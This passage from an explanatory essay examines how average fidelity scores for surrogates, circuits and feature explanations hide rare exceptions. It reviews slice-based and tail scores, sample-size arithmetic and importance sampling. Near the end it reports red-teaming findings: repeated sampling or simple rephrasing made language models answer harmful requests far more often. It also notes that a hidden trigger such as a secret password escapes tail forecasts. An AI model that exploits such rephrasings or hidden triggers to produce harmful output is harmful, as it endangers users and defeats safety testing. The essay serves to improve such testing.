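*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) proposes simple surrogate rules for three large models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, and tests the rules in four ways. Each model takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The proposed rule for TabPFNv2 and Mitra is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the model's attention to each one. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the model's internal representations of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row.

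They call a rule faithful only if it meets all of these criteria:

- Its predicted probabilities have an average correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
- Its answers agree with the model's at a *Cohen's kappa* of at least 0.8.
- It still holds after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model named in the rule.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for agreement that would happen by chance:

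kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two models would agree if each kept its overall proportion of each answer but assigned the answers at random. In the intensive-care example, "every patient survives" agrees with the logistic regression 96% of the time, but all of that is chance agreement, so its kappa is 0. A surrogate that predicted death for 4% of patients, as the logistic regression does, would have a chance agreement of 92.3%. It would need to agree about 98.5% of the time to reach a kappa of 0.8.

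Kappa corrects for rare answers, but it can still be high when a surrogate fails on a rare group of inputs. If a black box and its surrogate each output yes half the time and agree on 90% of inputs, kappa is 0.8. The surrogate could still be wrong on every member of a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs.

Interventions can test whether a model uses the mechanism the rules describe, which agreement alone can't show. When Biloš and colleagues made TabPFNv2 pay equal attention to every row in the layer where the vote seems to happen, its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what it would get by always choosing the most common class. The rules also predict specific failures. If TabPFNv2 relies on a weighted vote, flipping the labels of the rows with the most attention should cause errors, and it did.

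The rule for TabPFNv2 met all four criteria on 40 of 49 data sets, and the rule for TabICLv2 did so on 43. Mitra's rule had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model but was 4.5 points less accurate, so it failed the accuracy criterion.

Averages hide some failures here too. The TabPFNv2 rule also had an average correlation of 0.89, but the correlation fell from 0.93 on problems with two classes to 0.80 on problems with ten, below the required 0.85. Across all 49 data sets, the rule was on average 5.0 points less accurate than the model, but it passed on 40 of them, which required being within 3 points. If both results come from the same runs, the rule was on average at least about 14 points less accurate on the other nine.

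## What kind of score would penalise a missed exception?

An average combines the results for all the test inputs regardless of which input each result came from. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks measures of faithfulness into three parts: the comparisons a tester makes, a rule for assessing each one, and a rule for combining the assessments. A measure called infidelity, for example, squares the difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the actual change, then averages the squares. A tester who wants missed exceptions to count for more can keep the first two parts and replace the average.

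The capitals program fails on 12 of 195 countries. Description A mentions no exception, while description B includes the exception but wrongly extends it to 21 countries in Central America, the Caribbean and Mexico. A has the higher agreement rate, 93.8% against 89.2%.

### Separate scores for exceptions

The simplest change is to report conditional fidelity, here the agreement rate within one slice. A scores 0% on the exceptions and 100% on everything else. B scores 100% on the exceptions and 162/183, or 88.5%, on everything else. These figures show what is wrong with each description, but they don't say which is better. For a ranking, a tester can take the *balanced mean*:

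balanced mean = (fidelity on exceptions + fidelity on the rest) / 2

A scores 50% and B scores 94.3% on the balanced accuracy of EleutherAI's detection test, applied to exceptions. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses balanced accuracy to test whether language models can spot mistaken steps in a chain of reasoning, because most of the steps are correct.

The balanced mean penalises needless warnings very lightly. A warning raises it by covering a larger share of the exceptions than of the other inputs, so the warning no longer has to be right more than half the time. Suppose a third description predicts "undefined" for every country in South America and 88 countries elsewhere. Its warning is wrong 88 times out of 100, but its balanced mean is 76%, far above A's.

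### Putting a price on a miss

*Cost-weighted fidelity* makes this trade-off explicit. If a missed exception does *r* times as much harm as a needless warning, then

cost-weighted fidelity = (*r* × exceptions predicted correctly + other inputs predicted correctly) / (*r* × exceptions + other inputs)

With *r* = 1, this is the agreement rate. With *r* = 5, A scores 75.3% and B scores 91.4%. Their scores are equal at *r* = 1.75, the ratio found earlier.

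The balanced mean is the same formula with *r* set to 183/12, or 15.25, so it weights a miss only by how rare failures are. If the program failed only on Peru, the balanced mean would count missing that failure as 194 times as bad as a false alarm. But how much that miss matters depends on who uses the program, not on how many other countries exist. A tester who knows how much worse a miss is for users than a false alarm should choose *r* directly, and one who doesn't can report the score at several values.

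Both formulas require the tester to know which inputs are exceptions. The tester can know this when researchers planted the exception themselves. With an ordinary neuron or model, the tester has to divide the inputs into slices without knowing where the exceptions are.

### The worst slice

*Worst-slice fidelity* is the lowest conditional fidelity among a chosen set of slices:

worst-slice fidelity = min(fidelity on slice 1, fidelity on slice 2, …)

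The result depends heavily on the slices.

| How the tester divides the countries | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All countries together | 93.8% | 89.2% |
| South America, everywhere else | 0% | 88.5% |
| By continent | 0% | 8.7% |
| By continent, with the United States and Canada separate from the rest of North America | 0% | 0% |
| Each country on its own | 0% | 0% |

When countries are divided by continent, B's worst slice is North America, where it is right only about the United States and Canada. If those two get their own slice, B is wrong about every country in the remaining one, which covers Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean. A division can also hide an exception. If the tester sorted countries by whether their names have an odd or even number of letters, South American countries would be a small part of each half, and A would do well on both.

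When every input is its own slice, one mistake brings the score to zero. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines the corresponding *worst-case error*, the largest disagreement between an explanation and a model on any input, and proves that the average error can't exceed it. A limit on the worst-case error is a strong guarantee, which suits safety-critical uses. But the worst-case error can't rank two descriptions that are each completely wrong on at least one input.

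Someone therefore has to choose the slices. The describer is a poor candidate because they could pick slices on which the description scores well. People who will rely on the description can better say which groups of inputs matter to them, but they may still miss combinations of those groups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, show that the errors of a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone.

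The worst slice may also be one that nobody can describe well. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of models for medical patients, notes that the best achievable performance can differ between groups, which makes "worst case" hard to define. If the capitals program failed at random on half of all queries about Oceania, no description could predict much more than half of those answers. Once a description accounted for South America, Oceania would set its worst-slice score, and improvements elsewhere would not raise that score.

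### Searching for slices

A computer can also look for slices on which a model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding slices that are as coherent as possible and whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin. Without the coherence requirement, a search could return the set of all errors, which has an error rate of 100%, without showing what the errors have in common.

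*CASPER* (2026) reviews several methods. One, Slice Finder, trains a decision tree and looks for branches with unusually large errors. It can also try combinations of attributes, which allows slices to overlap, and use significance tests to narrow down the slices. Other methods group inputs by a network's numerical representations of them, or search for common attribute patterns.

These methods compare a classifier's predictions with the true labels. A tester searching for errors in a description would instead compare the description's predictions with the target's behaviour. For description A, a decision tree could isolate South America with one split if the data recorded each country's continent. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which searches by human-understandable concepts, acknowledges a similar limitation: it needs complete and accurate labels for the concepts that characterise the data.

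Recording more attributes helps, but the number of possible slices grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 9,920 slices that use one, two or three of them. *HiBug2* (2025) generates attributes for images automatically and uses a faster method to search their combinations. A longer list of slices also contains more that look bad by chance. For models that locate objects in images, *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) treats each proposed slice as a hypothesis and tests it statistically. A tester can also guard against chance results by searching for slices in one half of the inputs and measuring fidelity on the other half.

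### Averaging over the worst inputs

A tail average seems to avoid the need to choose slices. The tester picks a share *a*, such as 20%, and averages the error over only that share of inputs, the ones with the largest errors. In finance this is called conditional value at risk.

It doesn't help when each prediction is simply right or wrong. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that if a classifier's error rate is *e*, then

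error over the worst share *a* = min(1, *e*/*a*)

When the inputs are sorted with all the errors first, a tail longer than the run of errors contains every error, so its average error is *e*/*a*. A shorter tail contains only errors, so its average is 1. The tail average never falls as *e* rises, which means it can't reverse a ranking by agreement rate.

The worst 20% of the 195 countries is 39 countries. A is wrong about 12 of them (30.8%) and B about 21 (53.8%), so A still scores better. Over the worst 5%, both are wrong every time, so they tie. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) analyses such ties, which occur when every candidate's error rate is larger than the fraction of cases in the tail.

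*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits an explanation's average error *e* into the part from one slice of the inputs and the part from the rest. Neither part can be negative, so a slice that makes up a share *a* of the inputs can have an error rate of at most *e*/*a*. The tail average is the error rate a slice of that size would have if it contained as many of the errors as it could hold. It shows how bad a slice could be, but not whether the errors have anything in common.

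Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove a more general result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They consider an adversary who can reweight the test inputs, within a limit, to make a classifier's error rate as high as possible. This worst-case error rate ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary one, except that all classifiers whose worst-case rate reaches 100% tie. The adversary moves weight onto errors wherever they are, so only the number of errors matters.

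Their solution is to let the adversary reweight only whole groups, which the user has to supply. For one way of measuring the amount of reweighting, with a moderate limit δ, the worst-case error is

average error + √δ × standard deviation of the groups' error rates

If we apply this to the capitals program, the ranking of A and B depends on how we group the countries. With δ = 0.5, the value in their experiments, and two groups (South America and everywhere else), the adversary can raise South America's weight from 6.2% to 23.1%, so A's error rate becomes 23.1%. For B, the adversary does best by removing South America, which leaves 21 errors in 183 countries, or 11.5%, so B now ranks above A. (The formula doesn't apply to B here because it would require a negative weight.) But if Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean form a third group, B's worst-case error rate rises to 32.7% while A's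 stays at 23.1%, so A ranks above B again.

Hu and colleagues found a reversal like this on a set of census records. A classifier trained the ordinary way had an average error of 15.3%, and one trained against the group adversary had an average error of 18.7%. Under the worst reweighting of the two classes, the ordinary classifier's error was 30.4% and the adversarially trained classifier's was 19.1%.

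The weight each kind of case carries can also change once an explanation is in use. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) includes a theorem that a modest shift in the inputs towards a rare region where an explanation is wrong will expose its hidden error, even though the model hasn't changed. It proposes consulting a collection of explanations instead of one.

### When a tail average is useful

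A tail average becomes informative when errors vary in size. The earlier function returns |x| between −128 and 128, except between 40 and 52, where it returns 64. The description "returns |x|" has an average squared error of 15.75. A second description includes the altered stretch but is off by 4 everywhere, so its average squared error is slightly worse, at 16. Over each description's worst 5% of inputs, the average squared error is 315 for the first and still 16 for the second.

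If several simulators read the same description, the error on each input can be the share of simulators that got it wrong, rather than simply 0 or 1. In a parallel example from Zhai and colleagues, five classifiers are each right 90% of the time, and no two are wrong on the same input. If a user picks one of the five at random for each prediction, the average error on the worst 10% of inputs is 20%, compared with 100% for a single classifier. A tail average like this could likewise distinguish a description that misleads all the simulators on the same inputs from one that misleads them on different inputs.

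Li and colleagues get graded errors another way, by averaging the error among inputs with the same attributes and then taking the tail of those averages. If the only attribute is whether a country is in South America, A's error over the worst 20% is still 30.8%, but B's falls to 11.5%. With the finer regions, B's error goes back to 53.8%.

Their method also allows continuous attributes such as age, where few inputs may share exactly the same value. They train a model on part of the data to predict the error from the attributes, then use the rest to estimate the tail average, correcting for that model's mistakes. The tester still has to choose the attributes and the size of the tail. For the warfarin data, Li and colleagues suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The tester can instead set the largest acceptable error and report the smallest group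 size for which the tail average stays within it.

### Scoring only the unusual outcomes

Another way to focus on exceptions is to test descriptions only on the queries for which the capitals program returned "undefined". But this test gives the same 100% score to a complete description and to "always returns undefined", which is right about only 6.2% of countries.

If the target's behaviour is partly random, a wrong description can even score better than the right one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The "perfect" forecaster forecasts the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts zero, the long-run average. The "extremist" always forecasts the predictable part plus 2.5. Lower scores are better.

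| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist does worst overall but best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes tend to be the ones where unpredictable noise was large and positive, so a forecaster who always aims too high seems to have foreseen them. The *forecaster's dilemma* is that people who expect a review only after a disaster do best by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues mention the seismologists Italian prosecutors put on trial for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. The dilemma disappears in their simulations when the noise is small.

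Scoring the ordinary outcomes as well as the exceptions penalises the description "always returns undefined" for its false alarms. But this is only a partial remedy, because *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating cases by their outcome biases the evaluation by itself.

For example, suppose a different version of the program fails at random on 30 of 100 queries about island countries and on 18 of 900 other queries. One description is that the program always returns the capital, and another is that it returns "undefined" for islands. The table compares the balanced mean when the tester groups the queries by outcome and when they group them by a property of the input.

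| Description | Failures / successes | Mean | Islands / elsewhere | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns the capital" | 0% / 100% | 50% | 70% / 98% | 84% |
| "Undefined for islands" | 62.5% / 92.6% | 77.6% | 30% / 98% | 64% |

Grouping by outcome ranks the second description first, even though it is wrong about 70 of the 100 island queries, while grouping by input ranks it second. A tester can avoid this bias by defining the slices in advance from properties of the inputs. Lerch and colleagues add that it is also safe to group cases by what the forecaster predicted. For a description, this means taking every input for which it predicts "undefined" and measuring how often that prediction is correct, which is the warning's precision.

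### Scores for stated probabilities

"Fails on about 30% of queries about islands" is better than either description of the island program. To reward such a statement, a tester needs a *proper scoring rule*, which gives describers their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0.

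Giving failures extra weight breaks this property. If a failure counts 15 times as much as a success, a describer who knows that the true chance is 30% gets the best expected score by stating

15 × 0.3 / (15 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 87%

Giving island queries 15 times the weight of other queries avoids this problem, because the weight doesn't depend on whether the program fails.

For numeric behaviour, such as a neuron's activation, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, offer a way to emphasise extreme values while keeping the score proper. For each threshold *z*, the forecaster gives the probability *F*(*z*) that the value *y* will be at most *z*. The score is

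∫ *w*(*z*) × (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

where 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the value was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. Each threshold is a yes-or-no question with its own Brier score, and *w*(*z*) sets how much that question counts. A tester interested in strong activations can give the high thresholds more weight. Since these questions count on every input, including those where the activation turns out to be low, a describer gains nothing by exaggerating. The last column of the forecasters' table uses this score with all the weight on thresholds of 1.64 and above, and the perfect forecaster is first again.

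This score requires a simulator to give probabilities over a range of activations. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts. If all the weight is above one threshold, the score also can't distinguish forecasts that differ only below it. Under some weightings, Gneiting and Ranjan's score is not strict, meaning that a wrong forecast can tie with the right one in the region of interest. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* provides alternatives for these weightings. The gain from weighting may be small, though. In most of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues comparing two forecasts, tests based on weighted scores were no better at identifying the right one than tests based on ordinary proper scores.

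### What testers already use

Balanced tests are common for feature descriptions. Boggust and colleagues generally used 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature. *Xetrieval* (2026), which describes features in models that search for documents, also uses a balanced set. But these tests balance activating texts against non-activating ones. To balance exceptions against the majority pattern, a tester would have to identify the exceptions first.

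Some studies report conditional scores. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives results for different parts of the activation range in GPT-2 XL. On one version of its measure, the AUC falls from 0.85 for the top 1% of activations to 0.69 for the lowest quarter. According to *Unifying VXAI*, researchers who compute a surrogate's fidelity by class can take the classes from either the true labels or the black box's predictions. The choice can change which class an exception falls into. The true labels put Peru with all the other countries, since every country has a capital, while the program's outputs put it with the failures.

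Balagopalan and colleagues use worst-slice fidelity for surrogates, measuring how far the worst-described group falls below the average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses tail scores for circuits, reporting the maximum and high percentiles of a graded measure of disagreement with the full model. Researchers have applied group reweighting, automatic slice search and threshold-weighted scores to classifiers and forecasts. These methods could be adapted to descriptions of models, as could the cost weighting that Flores and colleagues analyse for classifiers.

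Reporting fidelity by slice requires no new method, but the slices have to be large enough to give reliable scores. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tests a language model that imitates people's answers to a survey. Its agreement with the real answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 overall but only 0.40 among conservatives. The researchers call the gap "suggestive" because the conservative sample was small.

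## How many tests does it take to catch an exception?

Separate scores for exceptions help only if the test contains some. If an exception covers a share *p* of all inputs and a tester draws *n* inputs at random, the chance of drawing no case of it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For an exception that covers 1% of inputs, 100 random tests miss it completely 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one case, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to be 0.05 or less, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for a small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so the tester needs about 3/*p* tests.

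| Share of inputs | Chance that 20 tests include a case | Chance that 100 tests include a case | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

EleutherAI's detection test uses twenty random counterexamples, so it would have an 82% chance of missing an error that appears in one in a hundred ordinary texts.

By the same arithmetic, if 300 random tests turn up no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that failures affect less than 1% of inputs. Those tests could easily miss an exception that affects 0.3% of inputs.

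Finding one case may not be enough, because a single mismatch looks like noise. A tester who wants a 95% chance of finding at least five cases, to see what they have in common, needs about 9/*p* tests, or roughly 900 for an exception that covers 1% of inputs.

Random sampling is wasteful when all the inputs can be listed. If the capitals program failed only on Peru, a tester picking countries at random would need 583 queries for a 95% chance of asking about it. Asking about each of the 195 countries once would certainly find the failure. A model that reads arbitrary text has too many possible inputs to test this way.

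### Five cases from a slice

Suppose a tester draws 500 inputs and five of them belong to a slice. If the description is right about all five, its conditional fidelity is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%. If it is right about four, its conditional fidelity is 80% and the interval runs from 28% to 99.5%. If it is right about 40 out of 50 cases, its conditional fidelity is still 80%, but the interval runs from 66% to 90%.

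A large sample doesn't help much if it contains few of the rare cases. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that even 10,000 samples give an unreliable estimate of a very low probability. Ten hits in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Small slices also make worst-slice fidelity unreliable. If a description is right 90% of the time in every slice and is tested on 20 slices with five cases each, a given slice has about an 8% chance of scoring 60% or less. The chance that at least one of the 20 scores that low is 82%. The tester would then report an exception that doesn't exist.

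### The tail of a circuit

For circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the worst cases directly. A circuit is a description in another form, since it claims that the rest of the network doesn't matter for the task. A tester can run it without a simulator. They took three circuits that other researchers had published:

- **Indirect object:** GPT-2 small reads "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and should continue with "Tiffany".
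- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 small reads "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and should continue with a number above 94.
- **Docstring:** A four-layer model reads a Python function with half-finished documentation and should name the next parameter.

To test a circuit, the researchers ran the full model on an input and recorded the probability it gave to every possible next token. They then ran it again, replacing the values passed along connections outside the circuit with those from a second input for the same task. If the circuit is complete, this should hardly change the output. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies use a weaker test that keeps all the outgoing connections of the chosen components, even those outside the circuit.

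They compared the two outputs by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ. If the model is certain of a token, a divergence of 3 (using natural logarithms) means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 5%.

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 inputs and 1,000 substitutes and ran all one million pairs. This was harsher than the original tests of these circuits. In the indirect-object task, for example, the original substitutes changed only the names, while the new ones could also change the place and the object. They argue that this is fair because the published account of the circuit doesn't depend on either. They also repeated the experiment with substitutes matched in the original way.

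| Task | Substitutes | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of substitutes. With free mixing, the indirect-object circuit does badly even on average, so the mean is enough to reveal a problem. The matched results are a better example of an average hiding failures. In those results, the same circuit's mean divergence is only 0.59, but its worst is 15 times as large.

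The inputs behind the worst results look ordinary. In one matched pair, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model continues with "Stephen", while the circuit continues with "Jacob", which would mean Jacob gives the necklace to himself.

Romantic objects are common among the failures. Two of the data set's eight possible objects, "kiss" and "necklace", appear in six of the ten worst pairs with free mixing and seven of the ten worst with matched substitutes. Several of those pairs share an input, so the counts are weaker evidence than they seem. But when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the freely mixed pairs by object, these two again had especially high divergences at the top percentiles. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, but they didn't test this. It also wouldn't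 explain why "basketball" appears in the other four of the ten worst freely mixed pairs.

Some of the docstring failures may be due more to the substitutes than to the inputs. Seven of the ten worst freely mixed pairs use the same substitute, a function with a parameter called "file". In most of them the circuit's top prediction is "file", although that word doesn't appear in the input.

Even on its ten worst pairs with free mixing, the greater-than circuit gave the same most likely answer as the model. The two diverged most when a late year such as 1694, after which few numbers are allowed, was paired with a substitute such as 1601, after which nearly all are allowed.

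### How many inputs for a high percentile?

The same study calculates how many inputs a tester needs to set an upper bound on a high percentile of divergence. The 99th percentile, for example, is the divergence that 99% of inputs don't exceed. A sample's own 99th percentile is often lower than the true one, so the tester uses a slightly higher value from the sample as the upper bound.

| Percentile to bound | Sample percentile used as the ceiling | Chance that the ceiling holds | Inputs needed |
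|---|---|---|---|
| 99th | 99.5th | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 99.95th | 99.9% | 31,236 |

For the 99th percentile, the ceiling is the sixth-largest of the 1,049 divergences. About ten of the inputs should come from the worst 1%, and the ceiling is too low only if fewer than six do, which has a 5% chance under the binomial distribution. A tester who uses the single largest divergence as the ceiling needs only 299 inputs, as in the earlier table, but will usually get a much higher ceiling.

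The formula requires independent samples. A million pairs built from 1,000 inputs and 1,000 substitutes aren't independent, because each input appears in a thousand of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 samples, which gives a 93% chance that the ceiling on the 99th percentile holds.

A ceiling on the 99th percentile also doesn't limit the worst 1%. If an exception covers 0.5% of inputs, the circuit could be wrong on all of them and still meet the ceiling.

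The choice of examples can matter before anyone tests a circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers can find a different circuit if they swap a few of the examples used in the search for equivalent ones.

### Sampling unevenly and correcting for it

A tester who suspects where an exception lies can test there more often. Suppose 1% of the questions people ask a chatbot are about South America. A random sample of 200 questions would contain about two of them, so the tester instead draws 100 about South America and 100 about other things. If the description is right on 10 of the first hundred and 95 of the second, the plain average is 52.5%, far below the description's accuracy in ordinary use. Weighting the two results by how common each kind of question is gives a fair average of 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 95%, or about 94%. The 100 South America questions also give a solid estimate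 of the description's accuracy on that topic.

This is a simple case of *importance sampling*, in which a tester draws some inputs more often than they occur and gives each a correspondingly smaller weight. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond Top Activations* to make human ratings of neuron explanations affordable. They wanted to measure the correlation, over 50,000 images, between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept in its explanation. Labelling every image would cost about $600 per explanation. A small random sample is cheaper, but it would contain few images of a rare concept.

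They therefore had SigLIP, a cheap model that matches images with text, guess which images show the concept. The chance of drawing an image was mostly proportional to

|activation − mean activation| × |guess − mean guess|

They gave this rule 80% of the weight and uniform sampling the other 20%, then corrected each image's contribution so that an image with ten times its normal chance of selection counted a tenth as much. This reached the same accuracy with about one-thirteenth as many images. People also made mistakes on about 23% of their ratings, and a better way of combining the ratings cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of three. The cost of evaluating 1,000 explanations fell from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160, with three people rating each of 180 images per explanation.

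Guided sampling helps more when the guide model recognises the concept well. *Beyond Top Activations* reports the error in the estimated correlation for neurons grouped by how well its guide, SigLIP, recognised the concept. Where SigLIP was nearly perfect, guided sampling cut the average error from 0.677 to 0.089. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was 0.268 with guidance and 0.271 without.

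Guided sampling is also a poor way to discover what an explanation leaves out. Suppose a concept appears in one image in a thousand, and the guide always detects it. The second factor in the formula is then 0.999 for images with the concept and 0.001 for the rest. If two images activate the neuron equally but only one contains the concept, the rule is about a thousand times less likely to pick the other, where the neuron fires and the explanation doesn't apply.

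Such images can still lower the correlation, since the researchers already know the neuron's activation on every image. But the raters will rarely see them outside the uniform part of the sample. That part supplies about 36 of the 180 images, and those 36 have only a 30% chance of including any example of an exception that covers 1% of the data.

### Trying to break the description

A tester can also write inputs from the description's claims, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit. If the description is "returns the capital", a tester who tries 20 countries at random has a 74% chance of including one in South America. If the program fails only on Peru, the chance of including it is 10%. Like the generation test, this method can't reveal an omission.

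Another approach is to search for counterexamples. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on using AI agents to explain features, requires explanations to survive "break testing" on edge cases. An agent can change its plan after each result, so it can follow up an odd activation that a fixed test would average in with the rest. But the post counts an explanation as comprehensive if it covers the majority of a feature's activations, so an explanation can meet that standard and still miss a large exception.

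If a search finds no exception, there may be none, or the agent may have looked in the wrong places. Finding an exception, as with the anchor rules, doesn't show how common it is.

In limited settings, a computer can settle the question by proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine a network and its circuit into one system that gives both the same input. They then use a verification program to check whether any input in a given region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. The region is typically every image within a small distance of a chosen image, so the check covers infinitely many inputs.

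The verifier can confirm that no such input exists, which sampling can never do. Circuits built this way were much more robust than circuits checked only on samples, which could fail after tiny changes to the image. But the experiments used standard vision models, and the guarantee covers only the chosen regions, so it doesn't apply to exceptional images that nobody included.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

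Models that choose their words partly at random can have exceptions in their outputs as well as their inputs. Angell and colleagues gave five language models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each, only 1.6% of the answers were harmful. The description "never answers these requests harmfully" would therefore score 98.4%. But with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

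Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling here too. They altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, and a second model has to judge correctly which answers are harmful.

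It also gives an estimate for only one exact wording. Rephrasing the requests, without trying to trick the model, often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability rose from 0.02% to 45%. A tester who tried only the original wording would have concluded that the failure was very rare.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict failures on inputs they haven't tested. For each query in a small test, they estimate the probability that the model shows a given bad behaviour. They take the ten highest values, put them on a scale where the upper tail should follow a straight line, and extend the line to a much larger number of queries. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72% of their forecasts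 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The forecast assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. It would fail for an exception with a separate cause, such as a secret password, because the ten highest values in a test without the password carry no information about its effect.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events. They estimated how often small language models with one to four layers would output a particular token when given random text of a specified kind. The true probabilities, measured with about four billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

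Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods searched for inputs that produce a given token, then corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. These methods fail when the search finds nothing. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but we can estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random.

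They therefore also tried a method that needs no example. It splits the model's final activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines parts from different samples. With *n* real samples this gives *n*² artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real sample did. This method was less accurate than searching but better than ordinary sampling.

All three studies require someone to say in advance which behaviour to look for. That suits a description like "never gives harmful answers", which names the behaviour that would refute it. It is less useful for "returns the capital", because the program could depart from that description in too many ways to list. A tester who estimates the chance that it returns a wrong city will not learn the chance that it returns "undefined".

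### An exception nobody thought of

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the romantic objects without having to suspect them first. They ran the circuit and the model on a large sample, sorted the pairs by how much the outputs differed, and read the ten with the largest differences. A tester can do the same with any description that takes little compute to run, such as a program or a surrogate. With a prose description, a million simulator predictions may take too much compute.

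Sorting by disagreement can still reveal only exceptions that the sample contains. The objects in the indirect-object sentences are a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask what the circuit would do if Mary had secret plans to give an atomic bomb. Drawing more samples from those eight objects cannot answer that. The 3/*p* rule cannot be used to detect this gap either, because *p* is zero in the test however often such sentences occur elsewhere.
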